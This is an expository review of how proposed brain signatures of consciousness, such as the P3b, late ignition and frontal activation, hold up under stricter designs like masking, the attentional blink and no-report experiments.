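# Why proposed brain signatures of consciousness keep failing stricter tests

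## Contrastive experiments and the signals they look for

A neural signature of consciousness is a measurable brain signal that the researchers proposing it think accompanies conscious perception in humans. The modern search for such signals dates from 1990, when Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for research into the "neural correlates of consciousness". In *Consciousness science* (2025), Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth attribute the timing of this call partly to new methods of brain imaging.

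Laboratories have since proposed many signatures. Several of the best-known ones weakened, vanished or changed form when experimenters used stricter conditions, such as not asking people to report what they saw. Researchers still disagree about whether the neural correlates of consciousness include the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*).

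The dispute matters in practice because doctors want to know whether unresponsive patients are conscious, and people now ask the same about octopuses, insects and AI systems. Anyone who uses a signature as evidence in such a case is treating it as a marker of consciousness, so any flaw in the human experiments behind it also weakens that evidence.

### What counts as a correlate

The neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the minimal neural activity jointly sufficient for a particular conscious experience, such as seeing a face. "Sufficient" means that whenever this activity occurs, so does the experience. A surgeon who could produce exactly this activity in a patient's brain would make the patient see a face, even in an empty room. "Minimal" means that if any part of the activity were removed, the rest would not be sufficient. Seeing a face also requires a beating heart and a working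 brainstem, but researchers treat these as background conditions because they support every experience alike.

The definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) was once looser. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000), began from a conference programme that defined it only as a brain system whose activity correlates directly with conscious states. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, quote his eventual definition, a minimal system whose state is sufficient, under given conditions, for the conscious state. Much of the later trouble arises because experiments show correlation, not the sufficiency this definition requires. De Graaf and Sack call any brain process that tracks perception in an experiment an "empirical" NCC, and leave open what part it plays.

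Researchers also distinguish the content of consciousness, which is what a person experiences, from its state, which is whether and how far the person is conscious, as when awake, dreaming, sedated or in a coma. Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, prefer not to call these states "levels" because they may not fall on a single scale. Most of the experiments behind the best-known signatures vary only content, in volunteers who stay awake throughout. A signal that separates seen faces from missed ones may therefore be of little use for deciding whether a patient is conscious, since it is also absent whenever a healthy, awake person misses a face.

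### One face, seen and missed

The standard way to look for correlates of content is the contrastive method, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. It compares brain activity when a person consciously perceives a stimulus with activity when the person does not notice the same or a nearly identical one.

Suppose a volunteer watches a screen on which the same faint face appears every few seconds, for a few hundredths of a second. Its contrast and duration stay the same, but she notices it only about half the time. After each flash she presses a key to report whether she saw it. After some hundreds of trials, the experimenter averages the brain recordings separately for "seen" and "not seen" trials, then subtracts the "not seen" average from the "seen" one. Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of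 consciousness*, describes the hope that this subtraction will cancel out the unconscious processing common to both kinds of trial and leave the neural correlate of seeing the face.

Faintness is one way among several to make a stimulus come and go from awareness:

- In near-threshold presentation, as in the example, the stimulus is so weak that small fluctuations in the brain decide whether the person notices it.
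- In backward masking, a second image follows the first, typically within about 50 milliseconds (ms), and keeps the first from awareness.
- The attentional blink occurs when people look for two targets in a rapid stream. They often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 ms after the first.
- In binocular rivalry each eye receives a different picture, and the person sees now one, now the other, although neither picture changes.
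- Continuous flash suppression is a lopsided form of rivalry. Vivid flashing patterns in one eye keep a weaker picture in the other eye out of awareness, sometimes for many seconds.
- Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while busy with another task. Experimenters usually run it in phases: people first do the task unaware of the extra stimulus, then do it again after learning about the stimulus, and finally have to respond to the stimulus itself.

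De Graaf and Sack call a design "strong" when the display stays identical and only perception changes, and "weak" when the experimenter slightly changes the display to control what people see. Weak designs give more certainty about what the person saw, so the label is not a judgment of quality. But masking experiments often show the mask earlier or for longer on one kind of trial, and the brain may respond to that difference as well as to the change in perception.

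The recording method limits what any of these designs can find. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp with millisecond timing, and averaging over many trials yields an event-related potential (ERP), the typical voltage curve after a stimulus. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same neural currents. Neither method can locate the source of its signal well, because different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same pattern outside it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen and maps the whole brain well, but it is too slow to show the order of events within a second.

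Electrodes inside the skull do better on both counts. Surgeons implant them in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some patients take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. Stockart and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio is ten to a hundred times higher than with scalp EEG. The electrodes also pick up high-gamma activity, power at about 70 to 150 Hz that researchers use as a proxy for local neuronal firing. However, surgeons choose where to place them based on clinical need, and the occipital and parietal regions at the back of the brain, where several theories expect to find the correlate of consciousness, often get few. A signal that disappears from a scalp recording may have become too small to measure, which weakens every argument based on an absent effect.

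### Three things in one subtraction

In 2012 two groups independently argued that the subtraction does not isolate the correlate of consciousness. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, and de Graaf, Hsieh and Sack, in another paper, divided the brain activity left after subtraction into prerequisites of the experience, the correlate itself, and consequences of the experience.

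Trials 41 and 42 contain all three. Before the face appeared on trial 41, the volunteer's brain may already have been more receptive, perhaps because she was more alert or attending more closely to the right part of the screen. The phase of the brain's 10 Hz alpha rhythm at that moment can also matter. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex sometimes made people see a flash of light, and the chance of seeing it differed by 15 per cent between opposite phases of that rhythm. None of this activity can be the experience of the face, because the face had not yet appeared, but it differs between seen and missed trials and so remains after the subtraction.

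Once she has seen the face, she recognises it, stores it, decides on her answer and holds that answer ready. She presses a key on both kinds of trial, so the bare movement largely cancels. Keeping a face in mind long enough to report it does not, because on trial 42 she had no face to keep. The subtraction therefore gives something like this:

seen − missed = difference in prerequisites + correlate + consequences

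The recording measures only the left-hand side of the formula. The formula also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that the processes add up and that a missed face has no after-effects of its own, such as the decision to answer "no".

Even brain activity that closely matches perception may not be the correlate of consciousness. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for forming memories, fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and stay silent otherwise, so consistently that experimenters can sort the trials by firing rate alone. Yet people who have lost this region still see from moment to moment and lose only the ability to remember what they saw. Aru and colleagues conclude that the firing of these neurons is a consequence of conscious perception. The neurons respond about 300 ms after the picture appears, within the period in which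 researchers look for the correlate, so lateness is not a reliable way to identify consequences. Prerequisites are just as hard to identify by timing, since the attention that helped a person become aware of a face may persist while they are seeing it.

De Graaf and Sack offer a thought experiment for telling a prerequisite of an experience from its neural correlate. If someone could produce the correlate directly, without the prerequisite, the experience would be unchanged. The primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, may be such a prerequisite. People with damage there can lose conscious sight, yet Crick and Koch argued that the region was probably not part of the correlate.

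A more practical remedy is to vary the prerequisites and consequences on purpose and see which signal persists. Lucia Melloni, who co-wrote the 2012 paper with Aru, had tried this with colleagues the year before. Their volunteers rated the visibility of a stimulus buried in visual noise. When people did not know what to expect, an ERP difference between seen and unseen trials appeared at about 100 ms. When they did know, they saw the stimulus about as often, but the early difference was gone. A late positive wave appeared when people had to load the stimulus into working memory, but not when they already held it there. The most consistent difference came at about 200 ms. This reasoning assumes that every route to awareness ends in the same correlate, and the experiment gave some reason to doubt this, because the timing of the signals shifted with expectation. Another remedy, the no-report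 design, removes the key press and infers perception by other means.

### Where and when the theories expect the signal

*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by proponents of five theories, four of which matter most for the experiments on signatures.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose leading proponent is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that a content becomes conscious when a brain-wide network, in which prefrontal cortex is central, broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Its proponents expect a sudden, fairly late "ignition" of prefrontal and parietal areas that settles into a stable pattern for about 100 to 200 ms. Because ignition should accompany each new content, the theory's defenders accepted, for a later joint test, that it should also occur when a picture disappears (*Beyond Cortical Signatures*,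 2026).

Integrated information theory (IIT), first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal power over itself. Its proponents locate this mainly in posterior cortex, and in the same joint test they predicted that activity there would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted. They also hold that silent neurons can contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, so comparing activity levels tests the theory only indirectly.

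Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory, starting from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. According to the theory, a first sweep of signals runs forward through the visual areas in about 100 ms and is unconscious, however far it goes. Conscious seeing begins when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, from about 200 ms. Frontal areas become involved only when the person attends to the stimulus, remembers it or reports it.

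According to higher-order theories, a perceptual state is conscious when the brain also represents that state, for example by tracking how reliable it is. Proponents have mostly looked for this monitoring in prefrontal cortex, and Seth and Bayne count evidence for a late onset as generally favouring these theories. Because people usually identify seen stimuli more accurately than missed ones, higher-order theorists also ask experimenters to match performance between conditions. Otherwise a difference in how well the brain processes the face could be mistaken for a difference in awareness of it.

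Seth and Bayne put the early onset at roughly 120 to 200 ms, which suits IIT and recurrent processing, and the late one at 250 to 400 ms. The disagreement is partly about which activity counts as a consequence of consciousness. Lamme would accept that the volunteer consciously saw a face she could not report, because her visual cortex had completed its exchange of signals. Dehaene would call that face preconscious, because he holds that being available for report and other uses is what makes a content conscious. On his view, an experimenter who removes all late, report-related activity as a consequence may also remove the correlate. Recordings alone can't settle this disagreement, but they can show whether a proposed signal is present each time people consciously see something.

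### The four signatures

Four signals have carried most of the argument.

- The P3b is a positive ERP wave over central and parietal scalp, usually from about 300 ms after a stimulus.
- Late global ignition is a sudden, nonlinear and briefly self-sustaining spread of activity when a stimulus becomes conscious.
- Frontal activation is stronger activity in prefrontal cortex when people see a stimulus than when they miss it. Much of the evidence for it comes from fMRI.
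- Gamma synchrony is the alignment in time of fast brain rhythms, above about 30 Hz, between neural populations. Crick and Koch had already proposed rhythms of around 40 Hz as a correlate in 1990.

The P3b, ignition and frontal activation are linked. Workspace theorists treat the P3b as a scalp trace of ignition, as does *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), and they expect ignition to involve prefrontal cortex. An experiment that undermines one of the three therefore casts doubt on the others. The main alternative scalp signal is the visual awareness negativity (VAN), a negative ERP difference over the back of the head about 200 to 300 ms after a seen stimulus. Researchers who think awareness begins early prefer it to the P3b.

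## Masking and attentional-blink experiments: the case for late ignition

Between 2001 and 2009, Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators in Paris argued that awareness of a stimulus begins late, roughly 300 ms after it appears, with a sudden response across much of the brain. Four of their papers contain most of the argument, and each after the first addresses a weakness in the one before.

### Words that people cannot see

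Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, flashed four-letter French nouns for 29 ms within a continuous stream of blank screens and patterned masks. Participants could read a word when blanks came just before and after it, but not when masks did. They were asked to silently name any word they saw. In separate tests, they noticed about 90 per cent of the visible words and 0.7 per cent of the masked ones, and they performed at chance when asked to pick the masked word from two options.

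The masked words still reached the brain's reading system. They produced 19 per cent of the fMRI activation that visible words did in the left visual cortex, and about 9 per cent in the left fusiform gyrus, a word-responsive region on the underside of the brain. They produced no detectable activation in prefrontal or parietal cortex, although visible words activated both. In scalp recordings, only visible words evoked a large P3, the late positive wave to which the P3b belongs. In a second experiment, people classified a visible word faster when the same word had appeared, masked, just before it, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case, which showed that the unconscious processing went beyond shapes. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that unmasking a word allowed the "ignition" of a large, correlated assembly of brain areas.

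Two things weakened that conclusion. The masks had already cut activity in the visual cortex to a fifth, so the lack of frontal activity might only mean that a weak signal had faded before it reached the frontal lobes. Dehaene and colleagues also accepted that some of the extra activity for visible words probably came from naming them.

### The attentional blink

In an attentional blink, the missed stimulus is as strong as the seen one, which removes the first weakness. Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene used the blink in a 2005 experiment. Participants looked for two targets in a rapid stream of letter strings, first a string such as OXXO and then a number word such as CINQ, French for "five". They answered a question about the first target and rated how visible the second was. The number word appeared either 258 ms after the first target, during the blink, or 688 ms after it, when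 the blink had passed.

Missed words evoked the first visual waves, the P1 and N1, at full size. Activity for seen and missed words began to differ at about 270 ms, and several later waves occurred only for seen words. By then the activity had spread through frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

The visibility ratings mattered as much as the brain recordings. People could place a cursor anywhere along a scale, but their ratings clustered at the two ends. In lecture slides from March, Dehaene (2026) still describes conscious perception in these experiments as "all-or-nothing", and the late-ignition argument depends on this premise. If awareness of a word switches on, its neural correlate should switch on too, whereas a process that only tracks how strongly the word drives the visual system should grow gradually. If awareness comes in degrees, a sudden jump in a brain response is no longer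 a reason to single out that response as the correlate of awareness.

### One digit, six delays

Comparing two conditions cannot show whether a brain response increases abruptly or gradually. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) therefore varied the delay between a digit and its mask in small steps spanning the threshold of awareness. Each of their twelve participants saw a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) for 16 ms near the centre of the screen. The mask, a ring of four letters, appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms after the digit appeared. Some trials showed only the mask. After an 800 ms pause, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and then rated its visibility on a sliding scale.

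The proportion of digits participants reported seeing followed an S-shaped curve. It hardly changed between 16 and 33 ms, rose sharply between 33 and 66 ms, and then levelled off, with an average threshold of about 44 ms. Accuracy in the comparison with 5 followed a similar curve.

Del Cul and colleagues then used the shape of this curve to sort the brain's responses. Every wave that a digit evokes might well be larger at 100 ms than at 16 ms, because the mask interferes less. A difference between these two extremes is therefore weak evidence about awareness, and they warned that many earlier masking studies had relied on it. They set two stricter tests.

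- The wave should trace the same S as the reports: its growth between 33 and 66 ms had to exceed its growth in the steps on either side taken together.
- With the delay fixed at 50 ms, where people saw the digit on some trials and missed it on others, the wave should differ between seen and missed digits.

Before applying the tests, they subtracted the response to the mask alone, so that what remained came mainly from the digit. The main waves behaved as follows, where P and N stand for positive and negative voltages.

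| Wave | Approximate peak after the digit | Size as the delay lengthened | Seen versus missed at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | 100 ms | no significant change | no significant difference |
| N1 | 167 ms | no significant change | no significant difference |
| N2 | 227 ms | grew steeply up to 50 ms, then more slowly | no significant difference |
| P3 | 370 ms | S-shaped, like the reports | larger for seen digits |

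The N2 grew with the delay between digit and mask, but it was just as strong on trials when the person missed the digit, so growth alone was not enough. It started at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a fixed time after the mask, as if the mask had cut short a process that was still building. Only the P3 passed both tests. Its curves for the different delays separated sharply at 270 to 300 ms, and an estimate of its sources in the brain placed the burst in a network that included ventral prefrontal cortex, with renewed activity in the visual areas.

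Del Cul and colleagues concluded that this late stage "can be regarded as a marker of consciousness", but their evidence was weaker than that phrase suggests. Three of the twelve participants had too few seen or too few missed trials for the second test, and the researchers called the statistics for the P3 "weakly significant", though both tests agreed and the theory had predicted the result. They classed the early stages as unconscious because they found no difference there, but more sensitive recordings might have found one. Missed digits also evoked a small P3. Stockart and colleagues list an experiment with electrodes inside the skulls of 13 patients in which letters below the threshold of awareness also evoked a P3, though it peaked earlier and was shorter. A P3 as such therefore does not mark awareness, so the claim has to be about a sudden amplification of it.

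### What "ignition" claims

Dehaene's group based its explanation on computer simulations of the global workspace, in which neurons in distant areas excite one another through long connections. A weak or brief input spreads through the network and dies out. A slightly stronger one makes the mutual excitation outpace the decay, and activity then climbs by itself to a high level. This is a bifurcation, meaning that a small, smooth change in the input leads to one of two very different outcomes, with nothing stable in between. It accounts for the steep middle of the S-curve, and it can also account for the 50 ms trials, because small fluctuations in the brain near the tipping point are enough to decide whether an identical digit is seen.

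Once ignited, the activity sustains itself for a while. The digit disappeared after 16 ms, but activity differed between seen and missed digits from about 270 to 400 ms. According to the theory, long connections broadcast the digit during this period, which makes it conscious.

In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, the slides of a February 2026 lecture, Dehaene says that only a subset of workspace neurons takes part in ignition, and that which neurons these are determines what the person is conscious of. Activity everywhere at once would be an epileptic seizure. The theory requires ignition with each new conscious content, even when nobody asks for a report, so it can be refuted. Ignition should last longer only when the person has to do something with the content. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature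 of conscious processing*, looked for the bifurcation when no report was required.

### Inside the skull

Scalp recordings could not show reliably that the late activity came from the frontal lobes. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from 176 sites inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. The patients saw words for 29 ms and judged whether each was threatening (*danger*, *kill*) or not (*cousin*, *see*). A mask followed half of the words and made them invisible, and the patients judged these no better than chance.

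For about the first 200 ms, masked and visible words produced very similar activity in the back of the brain. The activity then diverged, first in the occipital lobe (at about 215 ms), then in the temporal lobe (275 ms) and last in the frontal lobe (347 ms). At a given site, the effect of a masked word lasted 60 ms on average and that of a visible word 378 ms. Visible words affected 69 per cent of all sites, and masked words 24 per cent. In the frontal lobe, visible words affected 18 of 19 sites and masked words 6.

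Gaillard and colleagues also used the recordings to test whether distant sites worked together. They measured phase synchrony, which is high when the rhythms at two sites keep a constant timing relative to each other from trial to trial. Between 300 and 500 ms, visible words raised synchrony across the recorded pairs and masked words did not. The increase was in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz), whereas the group's own simulations had pointed to the gamma band (around 40 Hz). The researchers suggested that slower rhythms better tolerate the delays of long connections. That is plausible, but they acknowledged that they found the band by exploring the data. Gamma activity did increase within single sites, at first for both visible and masked words, but the increase lasted beyond 300 ms only for visible words.

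The last measure, Granger causality, tests whether adding one site's past activity improves a prediction of another site's present activity made from that second site's past alone. It also rose strongly for visible words after 300 ms. Gaillard and colleagues proposed that the sustained voltages, changes in rhythm strength, long-distance synchrony and Granger causality all reflected a single state, and that their convergence characterised conscious trials better than any one of them.

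The frontal evidence was narrower than the percentages suggest. All 19 frontal sites were in two patients, and none lay in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe. Too few patients had both frontal and posterior electrodes for the researchers to test whether the front and back of the brain synchronise, which would be the most important evidence for the workspace theory. They instead tested pairs of sites in opposite hemispheres and found more beta synchrony for visible words. A quarter of the voltage effects of masked words persisted to 600 or 700 ms, which the theory had not predicted.

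The comparison also shared the weakness of the 2001 study, because masked and visible words differed in what reached the visual system. Gaillard and colleagues subtracted the response to trials without a word, but this removes the mask's contribution only if the responses to mask and word add together. Del Cul and colleagues had found that they do not, since the mask's waves shrank as the digit's grew.

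### From signatures to tests

Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain* gathered the findings into four signatures of conscious access:

1. the amplification of activity until parietal and prefrontal circuits suddenly ignite;
2. the P3 wave on the scalp;
3. a late burst of high-frequency activity, which electrodes inside the brain pick up;
4. the synchronised exchange of signals between distant regions.

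Such signatures are appealing partly because they can be measured in people who cannot speak. In 2013 Sid Kouider, Dehaene and colleagues applied the logic of the digit experiment to 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months, who watched masked faces at several levels of visibility. In every age group, as in adults, a late slow wave increased abruptly at about the expected threshold. It began at around 750 ms in the older infants and 900 ms in the youngest, compared with about 300 ms in adults. However, the infants could not confirm that they had seen the faces.

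In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues published a sound-based test for patients who cannot communicate. They played tones in groups of five. A deviant tone at the end of a group evokes an early response in the auditory cortex whether or not the person is paying attention. A group that breaks the pattern of the groups before it evokes a late, widespread response, but healthy volunteers showed this response only when they were attentive and noticed the violation. Among eight patients, only those whom doctors judged to be conscious showed the late response. Its presence is therefore some evidence of consciousness, but its absence is only weak evidence of unconsciousness, because wide-awake volunteers who are thinking about something else don't show it either.

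### The stimulus was always the one to report

In all four Paris experiments, participants had to do a task with the stimulus whose visibility was being tested. They named the word, rated it, compared the digit with 5 or judged whether the word was threatening. Only participants who saw the digit had an answer to work out and hold in mind through the 800 ms pause.

These consequences of seeing the digit should switch on at the same threshold and follow the same S-curve. Del Cul and colleagues' two tests could therefore separate the early stages of vision from whatever follows the threshold, but not awareness from the uses people make of it. They acknowledged that a design without an overt report might show that people can see something consciously with only part of the global activity, or none of it. They also could not tell whether the late activity causes awareness, a question that Del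 Cul and others later studied in patients with prefrontal damage.

Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement in *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, asking ten patients for the tilt of a faint striped patch and whether they had seen it. Seen patches evoked a larger positive wave at 350 to 500 ms than unseen ones. They considered the wave consistent with a P3b and tied it to conscious report. The identification is loose, because they recorded the wave at the front of the head and the P3b is largest over central and parietal scalp.

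Gaillard and colleagues answered the objection about the task by noting that their patients had also worked on the masked words and seemed to find them harder. The patients did take longer over them (1,640 ms against 1,300 ms), though the difference was not statistically significant. But even if the patients put more effort into the masked words, they could complete the judgment only for the visible ones. Gaillard and colleagues doubted that dropping the task would settle the matter, because people would still read and memorise the words they could see.

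## Experiments without a report: the P3b

Gaillard and colleagues were right that people go on reading visible words after an experimenter stops asking about them. But an experimenter can give people a different task, so that they see a stimulus but don't need it for anything. In such a no-report design, people don't say on each trial what they saw, so experimenters have to establish this by other means, such as a questionnaire after a block of trials, a separate session in which people do report, or eye movements that follow what a person sees.

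Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, compare asking for a report to opening a refrigerator door to find out when the light inside is on. The light is on every time you check, so you learn nothing about it when the door is closed.

### The same squares in three phases

The psychologist Michael Pitts and his colleagues developed the experimental design behind much of the evidence against the P3b. In Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, 32 volunteers watched a grid of short white lines that kept changing orientation. On 40 per cent of the changes, some of the lines formed a square for 300 ms. Eight red disks surrounded the grid. The display was the same throughout, and only the instructions and the volunteers' knowledge changed.

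1. In the first phase, people watched the disks and pressed a button when one dimmed. Nobody mentioned the squares. A questionnaire afterwards showed that 16 of the 32 had missed all 240 of them.
2. In the second phase, people did the same disk task. The questionnaire had alerted them to the squares, and everyone now reported seeing them.
3. In the third phase, people ignored the disks and looked for an occasional diamond among the squares. They had to examine each square to reject it, but they did not press a button for it.

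The 16 who had missed the squares became aware of them in the second phase, while their task stayed the same. In the third phase, only their task changed. The 16 who had noticed the squares unaided serve as a check, because they were aware of them from the start.

Participants can't unlearn the squares, so the phases always come in this order, and practice or fatigue could also change the recordings. The researchers therefore subtracted the response to a random arrangement of lines from the response to the square within each phase, then compared these differences between phases.

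Shafto and Pitts, in *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm* (2015), repeated the design on 30 people with line drawings of faces. Their distracting task used green dots that circled over the faces, so people had to attend to where the faces appeared. The table gives the P3b as the difference, in microvolts (µV), between the response to the square or face and the response to its random control.

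| Stimulus and group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 (seen, irrelevant) | Phase 3 (seen, relevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, missed in phase 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 3.06 |
| Squares, noticed in phase 1 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 4.10 |
| Faces, missed in phase 1 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 2.78 |
| Faces, noticed in phase 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 2.67 |

Only the values in the last column differ reliably from zero. The P3b hardly changed when people became aware of the squares or faces, but it grew many times larger when they had to use them. The VAN, the earlier negative wave at the back of the head, did appear once people became aware. The 0.57 µV for people who spotted the faces unaided is less clearly zero. Shafto and Pitts used a strict threshold because they ran several tests, but this value would have passed an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The data are compatible with a small P3b for seen but irrelevant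 faces, about a fifth the size of the one for relevant faces.

In the experiment with squares, the disks lay around the grid, so people might have shown no P3b because their attention was elsewhere on the screen. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues tested another 20 people without the disks. Rectangles and patches of red lines alternated in the same place, and people looked for a particular kind of rectangle or a particular kind of patch. When people were looking for rectangles, rectangles evoked a P3b of 6.45 µV, compared with 2.04 µV for random lines. When they were looking for patches, rectangles evoked 1.49 µV and random lines 1.36 µV. The induced gamma rhythms that some researchers had also linked to awareness followed a similar pattern.

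Another 20 people looked for one target shape, such as a vertical ellipse, among others. The target evoked a P3b of 10.5 µV, the same shape turned on its side 4.5 µV, a different shape 3.1 µV, and random lines 2.0 µV. All the shapes stayed on screen for 300 ms, long enough to see easily, so the differences in P3b size reflect how closely each one resembled the target.

### Crossing awareness with the task

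The three-phase design has no stimulus that is relevant to the task but unseen. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard added this condition by using masks. Lines formed a square, or four of them turned red, for either 16 ms or 300 ms before new random lines replaced them. In a test after the recording, the 18 people in the final sample detected none of the 16 ms stimuli and about 98 per cent of the 300 ms ones. In some blocks they looked for a rare shape, making squares relevant, and in others for a rare number of red lines, making colour relevant. The P3b results below are again differences from random lines, in microvolts.

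| Condition | Squares | Red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Seen and relevant | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Seen and irrelevant | not significant | 1.7 |
| Unseen and relevant | not significant | 1.3 |
| Unseen and irrelevant | not significant | not significant |

The squares repeated the earlier result, but the red lines complicated it. Colours that people saw evoked a small P3b even when they were irrelevant to the task, so irrelevance does not always abolish the wave. Colours that people said they had not seen evoked a P3b of similar size, provided that colour mattered to the task. Pitts and his colleagues had thought that a P3b, though unnecessary for awareness, might guarantee it, and they now doubted that too. They also suggested a less dramatic explanation, that some people may have glimpsed a flash of red without being able to count the lines. The researchers excluded five of the original 26 volunteers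 because they had detected at least one of the 16 ms colours in the later test.

Other laboratories have obtained the main result. Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues reported in 2020 that visible pictures in a masking experiment evoked a strong P3b when people had to report them and no P3b when they did not have to. In his February 2026 lecture, Dehaene lists further experiments, including one by Schlossmacher and colleagues from 2020 in which people noticed irrelevant stimuli and the VAN appeared without a P3b.

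### Five mask delays and a wave that survives

Most of these experiments compare plainly visible stimuli with stimuli that nobody sees, whereas Del Cul and colleagues had varied visibility in small steps. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, also varied it in small steps, both with and without a report.

The 25 participants were shown a face for 8 ms, followed by a mask 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms after the face appeared. In one half of the experiment, they said after each trial whether they had seen a face, and they reported seeing one on 1, 4, 58, 89 and 95 per cent of trials, respectively. In the other half, they pressed a button only when a green ring appeared, which happened on 15 per cent of trials, with or without a face inside it. They therefore had to look at the right place at the right moment but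 had no reason to judge the faces. The researchers had chosen the time windows and electrodes using data from a separate group of 15 people and preregistered them.

They also registered what would count as a match with the reports. The wave had to stay flat between 17 and 33 ms, rise between 33 and 50 and again between 50 and 67, and then stay flat up to 83.

- The early P1 wave already grew between 17 and 33 ms, when people saw almost nothing. It followed the strength of the stimulus.
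- The P3b jumped in the middle of the range when people reported, much as Del Cul and colleagues had found. It also grew between the two longest delays, where the reports hardly changed. Without a report it never differed reliably from zero.
- The negative wave at the back of the head, which with faces is hard to separate from a face-specific response called the N170, grew too early and stopped growing too soon.
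- A negative wave at 250 to 290 ms over the front and centre of the head met all four conditions when people did not report.

Cohen and colleagues call this last wave the N2. Del Cul and colleagues' experiment also had an N2, which was as strong for missed digits as for seen ones, but the two may be different waves because the label means only the second negative wave.

The fronto-central N2 is the best evidence so far that something switches on with awareness when nobody asks for a report. However, it did not follow the S-curve in the half of the experiment where people did report. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it was cancelled out by the P3b, a large positive wave that begins at nearly the same time in nearly the same place. When they divided the participants by the size of their P3b, the 20 with the smaller waves showed hints of the N2 pattern and the 20 with the larger ones did not.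 The explanation is physically reasonable, and it would mean that decades of experiments with reports have hidden this wave. But the researchers thought of this analysis after seeing the data, and if they are wrong, a proposed signature of awareness is missing when people confirm that they are aware.

### The P3b without awareness, and awareness without the P3b

The P3b can also disappear when people still report what they see. In Melloni and colleagues' 2011 experiment, people rated what they saw, but the P3b disappeared when they already held the stimulus in working memory. This result is useful because it avoids the weaknesses of no-report designs.

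There is also evidence that a P3, or P300, can occur without awareness of the stimulus. In an oddball experiment, one kind of stimulus is rare and another frequent, and the rare one evokes a P3. In 2001 Bernat, Shevrin and Snodgrass reported this response to rare stimuli that people could not see. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) accept that several groups have found fairly late responses to invisible stimuli. The size and duration of the wave may still help distinguish seen from unseen stimuli, since the waves after unseen stimuli tend to be small or short.

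*Effects of a Manual Response Requirement*, a hearing experiment, found that the late positive wave for sounds that people noticed did not depend on having to press a button. The wave apparently depends on people using the stimulus to make a decision or keeping it in memory for later, however they answer.

### Did people really see the irrelevant stimuli?

Defenders of the P3b can reply that people did not fully see the irrelevant squares and faces, for example because they noticed them on only some trials. Dehaene notes that when experimenters ask, people report seeing between 50 and 100 per cent of the stimuli in the second phase. The numbers above allow a rough check. Suppose that the people who at first missed the squares saw only half of them in the second phase, and that each square they saw evoked a P3b as large as in the third phase. The average should then have been about 1.5 µV,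 but it was 0.23 µV. For the faces, the same calculation gives 1.4 µV, but the measured value was 0.13 µV. Missed trials can therefore explain some of the reduction, but not all of it.

The stimuli might also look fainter when people attend to something else, and a fainter percept might evoke a weaker wave. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh studied the relation between the P3b and how strong a stimulus looks, and titled their 2022 *eNeuro* paper *P3b does not reflect perceived contrasts*. Cohen and colleagues count it among the studies that connect the wave with the task.

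Another possibility is that the distracting task delays awareness. If a person notices the square at 350 ms on one trial and at 600 ms on the next, averaging across trials will flatten the P3b until it is hard to see. Dehaene finds this unlikely. The VAN did come later in the second phase, as the idea predicts, but no trace of a P3b appeared in a 600 ms window. The distracting task also demanded little on the trials analyzed, because the researchers excluded those on which a target appeared.

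The philosopher Ned Block raised a different problem in 2019, known as the bored monkey problem. A participant with little to do may name the faces to herself, wonder about them or try to remember them, so she may have the thoughts that a report requires even when she makes no report. Cohen and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude this. But it does not support the P3b as a signature of consciousness, because if people were thinking about the faces and still produced no P3b, the wave is even less closely tied to awareness than the experiments suggest. The problem does affect signals that remain without a report, such as the N2, because these might reflect idle thoughts about the stimulus.

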